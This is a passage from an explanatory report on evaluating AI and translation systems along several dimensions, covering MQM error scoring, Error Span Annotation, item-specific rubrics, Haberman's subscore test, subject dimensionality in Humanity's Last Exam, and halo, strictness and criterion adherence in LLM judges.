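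Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two European Union research projects between 2012 and 2018, is a larger catalogue of error types, from which evaluators choose those that suit the job. According to *Preliminary Stage*, a tutorial on the method, evaluators should base this choice on the specifications agreed between the client and the translation provider, because an error that is critical in one project may be minor in another. The tutorial also recommends converting penalties to a rate per word before applying a pass mark, and advises against using this scoring on samples of under 250 words.

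Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted MQM for research on machine translation. Professional translators read each translation with the whole document in view, highlight every faulty span, and give it a category and a severity. The main categories are:

| Category | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Addition, omission, mistranslation, untranslated text |
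| Fluency | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, register, inconsistency, garbled characters |
| Terminology | Terms that are non-standard, unsuitable or inconsistent |
| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for dates, currency, names and so on |

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. Readers would notice a minor error but not be misled by it. A major error adds 5 penalty points and a minor error adds 1, except that a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. Translators can also mark a personal preference as neutral, which adds no penalty. The score for a segment (one or more sentences) is the sum of its penalties, averaged over the translators who marked it. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) still describes 5 points for major errors and 1 for minor errors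 as the general rule.

Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by trying weights from 1 to 10 and picking the one that best combined a stable ranking of systems with an ability to tell them apart. They did not measure how many minor errors bother a reader as much as one major error does.

Suppose the correct translation of a passage in a medicine leaflet is "Do not take more than four tablets in 24 hours. Ask your doctor if the pain continues." System A changes "four" to "fourteen" and makes no other mistake. System B produces "Do not takes more then four tablet in 24 hours. Ask you're doctor if the pain continue."

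| | Errors | Accuracy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 major mistranslation | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| System B | 3 minor grammar errors, 2 minor spelling errors | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The totals are equal, although only A's version could lead a patient to take an overdose. The category penalties show the difference. Some versions of MQM would also show it in the total, because they add a severity level for critical errors, worth 25 points. Freitag and colleagues left that level out because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text.

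They also limited translators to marking five errors per segment, so the minor errors in a segment could never lower its score by more than one major error would. Juraska and colleagues report that recent evaluations, which score longer passages, no longer cap the total penalty at 25 points. Many minor errors in a long passage can now outweigh a serious mistranslation.

Freitag and colleagues applied the scheme to English-to-German news translations, including some by professional translators. The figures below are average penalty points per segment for the human translators and three of the best systems.

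| | Human translators | Tohoku | OPPO | eTranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.457 | 1.189 | 1.372 | 1.483 |
| Fluency | 0.150 | 0.303 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| All other categories | 0.222 | 0.526 | 0.591 | 0.596 |
| Total | 0.829 | 2.017 | 2.247 | 2.332 |

The three systems rank in opposite orders on accuracy and fluency, and their ranking on the total matches the accuracy ranking, as it usually did in the later data that Shayegh and colleagues analysed. But the fluency ranking depends on how fluency is defined. Tohoku lost 0.067 points for punctuation, against 0.013 for OPPO and 0.011 for eTranslation. Without punctuation, the fluency penalties are 0.236 for Tohoku, 0.271 for OPPO and 0.242 for eTranslation, so Tohoku narrowly comes first. Freitag and colleagues gave minor punctuation errors a low weight because software can easily correct many of them, such as the wrong style of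 quotation mark. A publisher with such software could reasonably leave these errors out and would get a different profile from the same annotations.

The study also shows how a catalogue can be incomplete. After a pilot run, Freitag and colleagues added a category called "non-translation", with a penalty of 25 points, for segments too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors. Systems lost about 28 times as many points in this category as the human translators did, so someone listing the mistakes of professional translators would have had little reason to include it. Human translators lost more points than the systems on additions (0.067 against the systems' average of 0.025), perhaps because they add words to make a text read well.

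However, categories did little to improve the ranking of systems. A separate group of professional translators gave each segment a single rating from 0 to 6. Their ranking of the ten sets of translations (three by people) matched the MQM ranking, except that two neighbouring systems swapped places.

### Error Span Annotation

Evaluators who only want a ranking can therefore use a cheaper method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark each error as minor or major but don't assign it a category, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared ESA with MQM on English–German translations from 12 systems and one set of human translations. The MQM annotators had experience with the method and earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA annotators, who were translators or bilingual speakers.

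Annotators typically took 49 seconds per segment with MQM and 34 with ESA. Both methods ordered 94.9% of system pairs the same way as an earlier MQM evaluation of the same translations. This result covers only one language pair, but it suggests that leaving out error categories does little harm to a ranking.

ESA scores don't provide a profile, because they don't show whether a system is weak on accuracy or on fluency. Kocmi and colleagues accept this because they designed ESA for evaluation, not diagnosis, and they point out that someone can classify the marked errors later. That only works for errors that annotators have marked. As a check on attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower in 86% of cases but marked the damage in only 56%. MQM annotators marked it in 76%. A profile made from ESA marks would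 therefore miss many errors that the annotators had evidently noticed.

Annotators don't always apply MQM categories consistently. Kocmi and colleagues had the same annotators repeat their MQM work two months later. The new marks overlapped with an old one in only 29.3% of cases, and in 11.6% the severity and main category matched as well. In the earlier study by Freitag and colleagues, one translator recorded relatively few accuracy errors and relied heavily on the category for awkward style, while another hardly used that category. Averaging over many segments doesn't help if annotators consistently draw the line between accuracy and style in different places, but more raters or clearer definitions would.

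*Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a variant of ESA in which a program first marks likely errors and annotators then correct its marks. This should save further effort, though annotators may be less likely to notice errors the program missed.

### Criteria written for particular items

An error category needs a general definition because it has to fit every translation, but a criterion that applies to only one item can be much more specific. OpenAI's HealthBench, whose mental health results appear above, has separate criteria for each conversation. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) says the benchmark also has broader headings, including accuracy, context awareness and communication quality.

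Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a baby's fever. The criterion "gives good advice" is hard to mark consistently, so a physician could instead write three specific ones: the reply asks how old the baby is, recommends urgent medical assessment if the baby is under three months, and does not suggest aspirin. The first belongs under context awareness and the last under accuracy. In another conversation, the accuracy criteria might concern the dose of an antibiotic. An accuracy score for the whole benchmark therefore combines many different pieces of knowledge, so a developer who wants to fix a low score has to look at the individual criteria.

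ExpertLongBench has a separate checklist for each of its 11 tasks, which span nine fields and include legal summaries, clinical notes and descriptions of proteins. Each checklist has 5 to 41 items. Ruan and colleagues wrote the checklists with experts for some tasks and expanded existing evaluation protocols for others. They also collected an expert-written answer for each of the 1,050 test cases.

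Scoring a legal summary takes two steps:

1. A language model goes through the system's summary and the expert's summary and extracts what each contains for every checklist item, such as the remedy sought.
2. Another model compares the two extracts for each item. If everything in the system's extract is also in the expert's, the item counts towards *precision*. If everything in the expert's extract is also in the system's, it counts towards *recall*.

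If the expert wrote "damages and an injunction" and the system wrote only "damages", the item counts towards precision but not recall. If the system wrote "damages and an apology", it counts towards neither. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a system scores well only if both are high.

Replacing rating scales with yes-or-no questions can also make criteria more precise. For instance, "Does the answer overclaim?" could become separate questions about the scope of a claim and its strength. In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, Mallinar, Faranesh and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google on answers about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. To keep the number of questions manageable, they used a small set aimed at the gaps in each answer. The questions produced higher agreement than traditional rating scales among experts,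 among non-experts and in automated scoring, and took about half the time.

Better agreement between raters is useful because a score then depends less on who gave it, but it doesn't show that the questions cover what matters. For example, two raters will readily agree that an answer mentions exercise, whether or not the advice suits the patient.

### Rules for a readable profile

Even well-defined dimensions can produce a misleading profile if raters have no rules for difficult cases. Jiang and colleagues' rubric for clinical reasoning, first published in September 2026, includes unusually detailed rules. It draws on tools for assessing medical students, clinical benchmarks and general research on how to evaluate reasoning. Its seven domains are factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnosis, reasoning about time, handling of uncertainty, safety and communication. Most have several sub-dimensions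 scored from 1 to 5. Nobody has tested whether raters agree when they use the rubric or whether its scores measure what they should. Its rules are still useful because the problems they address arise in any profile.

Under Jiang and colleagues' rules, a rater records each underlying error once and assigns it to one main sub-dimension. Suppose a model never asks whether a patient with a head injury takes blood thinners. The rater records this error under information seeking. Also taking points off for diagnosis, test selection and safety would make one error look like four weaknesses. Another score drops only if the error has a separate consequence, for example if the model's summary of the case ignores the gap and treats a bleed as ruled out. The rater links that lower score to the original error, so readers can see that both have the same cause.

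MQM has a stricter rule. If several errors affect the same stretch of text, the translator marks only the most severe, or, if they are equally severe, the one whose category comes first in the list. This keeps the counts simple but hides secondary effects. The rule also doesn't prevent double counting when one mistake affects two separate stretches. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of "I've entered the burrata dimension", which a system translated with a German verb for entering data. The wrong verb also led to the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked two errors for one mistake. Adding up penalties would penalize the mistake twice, whereas the annotator could allow for the common cause in the overall score, which was 70 out of 100.

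Scoring should separate "not applicable" from "poor". The people who write a test case decide in advance which sub-dimensions it requires. If nobody has asked about tests and no decision on testing is needed, test selection is not applicable. If the case requires a test and the model doesn't mention one, test selection is poor. Raters who leave the score blank in both situations reward the model for skipping a hard part of the case.

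**Withhold a summary when a part cannot be judged.** Sometimes a rater can't give a score, perhaps because the case notes are ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues call this "indeterminate" and require a reason. Suppose a domain has four sub-dimensions and a response scores 4 on three of them. The domain score then depends on why the fourth has no ordinary score:

| Fourth sub-dimension | Domain score |
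|---|---|
| Not applicable | 4.0, the mean of three scores |
| Applicable, but the response omits it and scores 1 | 3.25, the mean of four scores |
| Indeterminate | None, but the three known scores still appear |

In the indeterminate case, the missing score could be anything from 1 to 5, so the true mean lies between 3.25 and 4.25. Reporting 4.0 would hide that uncertainty. The rule's drawback is that a benchmark with many ambiguous cases will have many missing summaries, and if hard cases are more often ambiguous, the remaining summaries will mostly describe easy ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report how often raters could not judge, and why.

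They also keep dangerous errors separate from the scores. Before seeing any responses, the case authors list the actions and omissions that would be unsafe. A response that contains any of these errors gets a flag, which good scores elsewhere can't remove. An unflagged response contains none of them, but may still be unsafe in a way the case authors didn't foresee.

### Whether fine criteria reward box-ticking

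Detailed criteria may favour qualities that are easy to check. A checklist can record that an answer mentions side effects more easily than it can record that the answer weighs them sensibly, and developers who train a system on the checklist will get more mentions. Ruan and colleagues found some evidence of this risk. The models they tested, all released by early 2025, produced content for more than 67% of the required checklist items, but the best of them had an average F1 score of only 26.8%. One of these legal summaries might have a cause of action, a legal basis and a remedy in the right places, with much of the content wrong or incomplete, and a checklist that recorded only whether each item was present would miss those errors.

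ExpertLongBench avoids that weakness, which comes from checking only whether an item is present, by comparing each item's content with an expert's answer. Other evaluators can do the same if they collect expert answers. Jiang and colleagues add some rules against padding. A model gets no credit for merely listing several possible routes to emergency care. Failing to ask an essential question normally limits the information-seeking score to 2 out of 5, and extra questions can't make up for it.

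Freitag and colleagues reply more generally that any overall rating of a translation already depends on the errors a rater has noticed. On this view, a single mark has the same bias towards easily noticed faults, but nobody can inspect that bias. The argument is persuasive for translation, where most faults are in a particular place in the text, but less so for qualities such as sound judgement or a suitable tone, which may depend on the whole answer.

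The ESA experiment gives the objection some support. When Kocmi and colleagues calculated scores from the marked errors alone, without the annotators' overall scores, the ranking of systems agreed less well with the earlier MQM evaluation. The annotators' lack of MQM training may explain part of this, since professionals who only marked errors did as well as ESA did with its overall scores. But the random-word test shows that annotators can lower the overall score for a fault without marking it. Asking for an overall score after the detailed criteria takes little effort, and an answer that passes every criterion but gets a low overall score may point to a property missing from the list.

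## Whether separate scores measure separate things

A profile with eight rows may contain fewer than eight separate pieces of information. If every scribe that scores well for thoroughness also scores well for usefulness, the usefulness row adds little. The argument for separate scores depends on systems being better on some properties than others. Careful definitions alone can't establish that, so evaluators have to check whether the scores are closely correlated in practice and, if they are, work out why.

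### Why scores move together

Suppose the accuracy and completeness scores of a set of clinical notes have a correlation of 0.9. One explanation is that the two abilities are themselves correlated. A scribe with good speech recognition mishears fewer drug names and also misses fewer. In that case the scores are correct, and an evaluator could drop one and lose little information.

Another explanation is *halo*, in which a rater's overall impression affects scores that should be separate. A physician who likes how a note reads may rate its accuracy too highly. Suppose a note deserves 2 for accuracy and 4 for organisation, and the physician's overall impression is 3. If each score ends up halfway between what the note deserves and that impression, the physician gives 2.5 and 3.5. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1, and the profile understates the note's weakness in accuracy.

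The definitions may also overlap. If a missed allergy counts against both completeness and safety, the two scores fall together however careful the rater is. Jiang and colleagues' rubric guards against this by requiring raters to record each underlying error only once.

A correlation doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Evaluators can look for overlap by counting how often raters entered the same fault under two headings. They can look for halo by giving each dimension to a different rater and seeing how far the correlation falls.

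Evaluators also need to decide whether to correlate scores across notes or across products. Noisy recordings make every scribe less accurate and less complete, so accuracy and completeness scores can rise and fall together from note to note even if one product is the most accurate and another the most complete. A hospital choosing a scribe needs to know how the scores vary between products.

### Haberman's test

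Exam boards have a similar problem. Many give each candidate a total and a subscore for each part of the exam, and candidates use the subscores to decide what to study. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposed a way to decide whether a subscore is worth reporting, based on how large its errors are.

Haberman's test uses the idea of a true score, the average a candidate would get over many equivalent exams. An observed score is the true score plus luck. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores, so a reliability of 0.60 means that 40% of the variation comes from luck. A subscore passes the test only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total score does. The total can predict it better because it includes more questions, so luck affects it less.

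In symbols, a subscore is worth reporting if

r_s > ρ² × r_x,

where r_s is the reliability of the subscore, r_x is the reliability of the total, and ρ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total.

Each side is a squared correlation with the true subscore, which is the share of the true subscore's variation that a straight-line prediction can capture. For the observed subscore, that share is its reliability. The observed total's correlation with the true subscore is ρ times the correlation between the true and observed totals. The square of that second correlation is r_x, so the observed total's share is ρ² × r_x.

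Suppose the subscore has a reliability of 0.60 and the total has a reliability of 0.95. If the true correlation is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.81 × 0.95 = 0.77. This is above 0.60, so the total is the better predictor and the subscore isn't worth reporting. If the true correlation is 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.49 × 0.95 = 0.47, which is below 0.60, so the subscore is worth reporting. The break-even correlation is about 0.79.

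*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies the test to an American exam for prospective primary school teachers. The exam has 30 questions in each of four subjects.

| Share of variation in the true subscore predicted by | Reading | Mathematics | Social studies | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subscore | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| The total | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
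| Both together | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only mathematics passes. The bottom row shows that a weighted combination of subscore and total is better than either alone. Sinharay and colleagues illustrate this with an invented candidate who scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but had a nearly average total. The total alone predicts a true mathematics score of 18.3, the subscore alone predicts 13.1, and the combination predicts 14.4.

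Many real subscores fail the test. Sinharay and colleagues cite a survey of 25 exams in which 16 had no subscore that passed. Simulations in the same survey suggested that, to pass, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85.

A long section doesn't guarantee a useful separate score. In a school reading test, a 55-question vocabulary section had a reliability of 0.85, but the total score predicted the true vocabulary score slightly better, at 0.87. Vocabulary made up so much of the test that the total measured almost the same thing with slightly less noise.

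To show the problem with short subscores, Sinharay and colleagues split the teachers' exam into three similar forms, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. On one form, 384 candidates scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science. A tutor would probably tell them to work on science. But on each of the other forms, only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science. Another 373 candidates had roughly the opposite pattern, and they scored higher in science on the other forms only about half the time, partly because science scores were lower on average.

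The quantities in Haberman's test are estimates. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) criticises the original method for ignoring their sampling error, and Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, showed how to add significance tests. *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) gives a shortcut that estimates the ratio of the two sides as 1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂, where r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for noise. If r₁ is 0.59 and r₂ is 0.82, the ratio is about 0.9, which is below 1, so the total predicts better.

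AI evaluators can often run thousands of test items, which makes each system's scores reliable, but they may have only a few dozen systems to compare, which makes the correlations between scores uncertain. Adding items also can't make two properties distinct. If the scores for accuracy and completeness fail a test of distinctness, for example, the two might still be quite different abilities that a particular set of questions can't separate.

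### The subjects in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject categories, including mathematics, chemistry and the humanities. Readers often treat its subject scores as evidence that a model is better at, say, chemistry than mathematics. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested whether the scores support such comparisons.

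They gave 513 text-only multiple-choice questions to 37 language models and kept the 29 models that gave usable answers to at least 95% of them. They also dropped 85 questions that none of the 29 got right, which left 428. Then they fitted a standard model from exam research:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)]).

Each AI model has one ability, θ. Each question has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If an AI model is particularly weak in chemistry, it will do worse on chemistry questions than its θ predicts. So the researchers checked whether models' results on questions from the same subject were more alike than θ alone would explain.

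With only 29 models, chance produces some apparent grouping by subject. To find out how much, the researchers simulated hundreds of datasets of the same size in which each model had a single ability and the subject labels made no difference. The results form the null distribution, the range of grouping to expect from chance alone.

| Statistic | Real data | Average with one simulated ability | Compared with the simulations |
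|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the main answer patterns that subject explains | 3.5% | 3.1% | Ordinary (the cut-off is 4.2%) |
| Extra similarity between questions on the same subject (Cohen's d) | 0.016 | 0.006 | Ordinary (the cut-off is 0.047) |
| Lowest correlation between ability in one subject and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | Ordinary |
| Typical correlation between models' rankings in two subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | Lower than in all but 0.6% of simulations |

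The first three rows fit a single dominant ability, which Sharma and colleagues call a general reasoning factor. The simulation was necessary because it shows that one ability produces a correlation of 0.81 in a sample this small. Without the simulation, someone could read 0.81 as a sign that subjects differ, or as proof that they are redundant.

In simulations of models with two or three separate abilities, the statistic in the top row detected them at least 79% of the time when their correlation was 0.8 or lower, but only about a third of the time when it was 0.9. Clearly distinct subject abilities are therefore unlikely, but slightly distinct ones remain possible.

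The last row is harder to explain. Rankings changed between subjects more than they would if the models differed in only a single ability, and about as much as the researchers would expect from separate abilities correlated at 0.5 to 0.6. But the top-row statistic would almost certainly have detected abilities that distinct. Perhaps the models differ in skills used across subjects, such as calculation or recall, and some subjects depend more on one skill than others do. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their subject-based statistics can't detect such skills.

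The study covers about 21% of the benchmark. Models can sometimes get a multiple-choice question right by eliminating options, without knowing the subject. Three subjects had only 18, 22 and 26 questions, close to the minimum of about 20 from exam research. When the researchers added seven models with more missing answers, subject explained 4.3% of the variation, just over the cut-off for 29 models. They did not calculate a cut-off for the larger group, so this result is inconclusive. The questions also measured least precisely at the top of the range, above nearly all of the models in the study (the highest-scoring was Claude Opus 4.7), and stronger new models will fall there.

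On a leaderboard, a lead in the chemistry column of this subset isn't good evidence of a special ability in chemistry. This applies only weakly to dimensions such as accuracy and brevity, because the subjects differ in topic, but all their questions test whether the answer is right. Accuracy and brevity are different requirements for the same answer, and they can conflict, as when a scribe leaves out a qualification to keep a note short.

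### Twelve AI judges marking essays

A program can check multiple-choice answers against a key, so halo can't arise. Most dimensions in a scribe's profile need a rater, and that rater is increasingly a language model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited 12 such judges with methods that exam researchers developed for human markers. The work is a preprint, but Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data and reports the hypotheses that failed.

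The main test used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. Markers score five competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, including several successive versions of the same models, scored every essay three times. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection, in which two trained people had marked each essay independently. The provider withdrew Sunkavalli's access to the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, before the English round. The study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

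On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points, or about a fifth of the scale. Their correlations with the human scores were 0.50 and 0.53, and all twelve judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing between the two by correlation would therefore miss almost all of the difference in strictness.

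On the English essays, the two trained people differed in strictness by at most 1% of the scale, while the most and least strict of the eleven AI judges were 15% to 33% apart. The extremes of a larger group are usually further apart, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the AI judges' was still 8 to 15 times larger. Rewording the Portuguese instructions left the judges in nearly the same order of strictness (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English ones changed the order considerably (0.56).

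These differences matter most when there is a pass mark. With Amazon's Nova Lite as judge and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed on the human score but failed on the AI score. Adjusting Nova Lite's scores against 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, although another 16% then passed when they should have failed. A fixed adjustment can't do much better if a judge's strictness varies with essay quality. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were harsher towards good essays than weak ones, and on another they were harsher towards weak ones. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge made them steadier but no closer to the human scores.

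Sunkavalli also checked whether correcting for strictness changed which judges agreed most with people, and found no reliable change. So a strict judge isn't necessarily a poor choice, as long as someone measures its strictness before using its scores.

**Version shifts.** All five comparisons between an older model and its successor showed a change in strictness too large to be chance.

| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
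|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years would see its pupils' average score fall by 133 points even if they wrote equally well. Such shifts clearly changed agreement with human markers in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that agreement would stay the same and the shifts would go unnoticed. A more direct check is to have both versions score the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the shifts at least 86% of the time, and the smallest shift needed about 100.

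Differences in strictness between judges can also create a false profile. Suppose an evaluator uses Llama 3.3 70B to score grammar and Sonnet 4.6 to score argument. Spread evenly over the five competencies, the 219-point difference between them is about 44 points each, more than one step on the scale. Pupils would appear better at grammar than at argument. The same can happen if a provider updates the judge after it has scored half the dimensions.

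**Halo.** To measure halo, Sunkavalli first had to remove the ordinary reasons why an essay's scores go together, and did so with this model:

log(P_k / P_k₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k.

The left side is the log odds that a judge gives score level k instead of the level below. These log odds depend on the essay's quality (θ), the judge's strictness (α), the difficulty of the competency (δ), a small effect of repetition (ρ) and how hard level k is to reach (τ_k). The difference between an actual score and the model's prediction is a residual. If a judge scores many essays higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, its residuals for the two competencies correlate. The average of these correlations measures halo.

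The planned comparison set AI judges' scores on the Portuguese essays against trained people's scores on two of the English essay sets. The judges averaged 0.26 and the combined human figure was 0.15, a difference just beyond the margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. Because the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages and with different scoring guides, Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the same traits the people had used, and the result reversed.

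| Comparison | Halo in AI judges | Halo in trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: Portuguese essays for judges, English for people | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Same essays and traits, ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and traits, ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures rose sharply even though the people's scores had not changed, probably because the later analysis put two people and eleven AI judges into one model. The estimate of each essay's quality then mostly reflects the AI judges' scores, and when a person consistently disagrees with them about an essay, the disagreement looks like halo. If so, the reversed comparison favours the AI judges. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved and adds that the check was made only after an outside reviewer objected to the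 original result, so a result in the other direction might never have been checked as closely.

The audit found that scoring each competency in a separate call was a partial remedy. Normally each judge gave all five competency scores in one response. When six of the cheaper judges scored 125 essays with separate calls, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This suggests that about half of the excess correlation came from giving the scores together. The rest could come from overlapping definitions, real patterns in pupils' writing, or an overall impression that the judge forms in each call, since it still reads the whole essay.

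Scoring each dimension in a separate call multiplies the cost by the number of dimensions. Less halo also doesn't in itself mean better scores, because a judge that scored at random would have no halo.

### Whether a judge's verdict follows from its criteria

An AI judge often scores several criteria and then gives an overall verdict, which readers naturally assume follows from the scores. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring whether it does with *schematic adherence*, the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its own criterion scores explain.

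To calculate it, an evaluator fits a regression that predicts the verdict from the criterion scores, then computes

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors) / (variance of the verdicts).

If a judge's verdicts have a variance of 4 and the prediction errors have a variance of 1, its schematic adherence is 75%. The other 25% of the variance in its verdicts comes from something the criterion scores don't capture.

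Feuer and colleagues applied this to Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries whose answers are graded by AI judges. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the criterion scores left more than 90% of the variation in verdicts unexplained. Correlations between most of the criteria were also above 0.93, a problem they call factor collapse. When a judge has both problems, its criterion scores amount to roughly one number, and its verdict depends mostly on something else.

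Low adherence might mean that the judge is inconsistent, or that it rewards something outside the rubric, such as length. The judge's score might also reflect a real fault that no criterion covers. The human annotators in the Error Span Annotation experiment similarly lowered a translation's overall score for damage they had not marked.

The judge may also combine its criteria in a complicated way, for example by ignoring style whenever an answer is wrong. A simple weighted sum would miss this, so Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, allow for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. They then treat √(1 − R²) as a measure of the judge's bias. This measure is about 0.95 when the criteria explain 10% of the variation, which seems too harsh if the judge's scores reflect a quality that the rubric left out.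 They say that these values usually reflect weaknesses in the benchmark's design more than random failures of a particular judge.

High adherence doesn't prove that a judge is good either. If a judge forms an overall impression and copies it into every criterion, the criterion scores will predict the verdict perfectly, so schematic adherence will be 100% even though the profile is worthless. Reading adherence together with the correlations between criteria helps, but neither measure involves a trusted judgement of the answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that any question about the judge itself requires either reference labels or a test with reworded instructions.

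### When one system breaks the pattern

A system can score well on one property and badly on another even when the two are highly correlated across many systems, and this may be the case that matters most. Suppose accuracy and completeness have a correlation of 0.95 across fifty scribes. One vendor then releases an update that sometimes drops the word "not". The notes still cover everything, but "not allergic to penicillin" becomes "allergic to penicillin". The correlation came from scribes without this fault, so it doesn't show that the updated scribe's complete notes are accurate.

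Haberman's test isn't designed to catch such a system, because it compares average squared errors over a whole group. A total that predicts slightly better for 49 systems can beat a subscore that predicts much better for the fiftieth. The weighted combination of subscore and total can also obscure a problem. It raised the invented candidate's mathematics score from 12 to 14.4, closer to the average, which is sensible if the low score was partly luck but weakens the warning if a scribe has a real fault. A clinic that checks for dangerous errors should therefore look at the unadjusted score as well.

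The correlation between two scores also depends on which systems are compared. Suppose that, across all the products on the market, general quality contributes 90 units of variance to each score and the specific property contributes 10. The scores then have a correlation of 0.9. If a hospital shortlists products of similar general quality, reducing that contribution from 90 units to 10, the correlation drops to 0.5. Reliability changes too, because *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* points out that it depends on how much the scored samples vary in true quality as well as on the size of the errors. A dimension that seems redundant on a public leaderboard may therefore be useful for choosing between shortlisted products, but only if there are enough items to measure it well.

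Most apparent exceptions are due to luck. With fifty systems and eight scores each, about 20 of the 400 scores will fall outside their 95% margins of error by chance. Sinharay and colleagues report Haberman's finding that, on existing exams, the gap between a candidate's subscore and the subscore predicted from the total is usually too unreliable to trust.

An evaluator can usually run an AI scribe on another 300 consultations, whereas an exam board can't easily ask a candidate to answer another 300 mathematics questions. If the scribe's low accuracy score was due to chance, most of the shortfall should disappear on the new recordings. If the score stays low, the hospital has good reason to act on it, even if accuracy and completeness are closely correlated in other products.

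## What makes a reference judgement trustworthy

The fourth premise of the argument for separate scores is that each property has a trustworthy reference. A hospital that reruns a scribe on 300 new consultations relies on this premise, because a physician or a program has to decide which new notes are inaccurate. If those decisions are often wrong, adding consultations only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

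### Where a reference gets its authority

Evaluators can choose among six main kinds of reference, and different evidence would show each of them to be wrong.

| Reference | Example | Evidence that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal check | A program runs tests on code that an AI system wrote | A correct solution fails the tests, or a faulty one passes |
| Measured outcome | Hospital records show whether a patient whom a chatbot told to stay at home needed emergency care that week | The outcome had another cause, or the records are incomplete |
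| Planted fault | A researcher deletes an allergy from an accurate note | The change did no harm, or the note already had another fault |
| Expert panel with adjudication | Three physicians rate a note separately, and a fourth settles their disagreements | A second panel with the same evidence reaches different verdicts |
| One expert | A senior physician checks a note against the transcript | A colleague disagrees, or the same physician does a month later |
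| Majority of lay raters | Most of ten patients call a leaflet clear | Readers who called it clear can't follow its instructions |

Formal checks, measured outcomes and planted faults don't depend on anyone's opinion of the individual item, so they are easy to repeat. But someone still has to choose the check, outcome or fault, and that choice may not match the property being tested. For example, a patient can recover after bad advice, so outcomes are better evidence of the quality of advice across a thousand cases than in one.

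Planted faults are useful because the researcher knows exactly where they are. Kocmi and colleagues, for example, put random words into translations to see whether annotators would notice. But the result applies only to similar faults, and a plausible mistranslation is much harder to spot than a random word. Planting a fault also doesn't establish that the rest of the text is sound.

The best kind of reference depends on the dimension. A program can check whether a clinical note has all the required headings, but only someone with the recording can check it for invented statements. Patients are poor judges of whether the dose in a leaflet is right, though they can judge well whether the leaflet is clear. A profile whose scores all come from one physician may therefore have strong references for some dimensions and weak ones for others.

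Majorities can also share a bias. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for AI judges, took some of its items from a collection of human votes between pairs of answers. The voters had chosen the longer answer in about 70% of usable comparisons. Longer answers may often be better, but more votes of the same kind wouldn't show whether these were better.

### How a panel reaches a verdict

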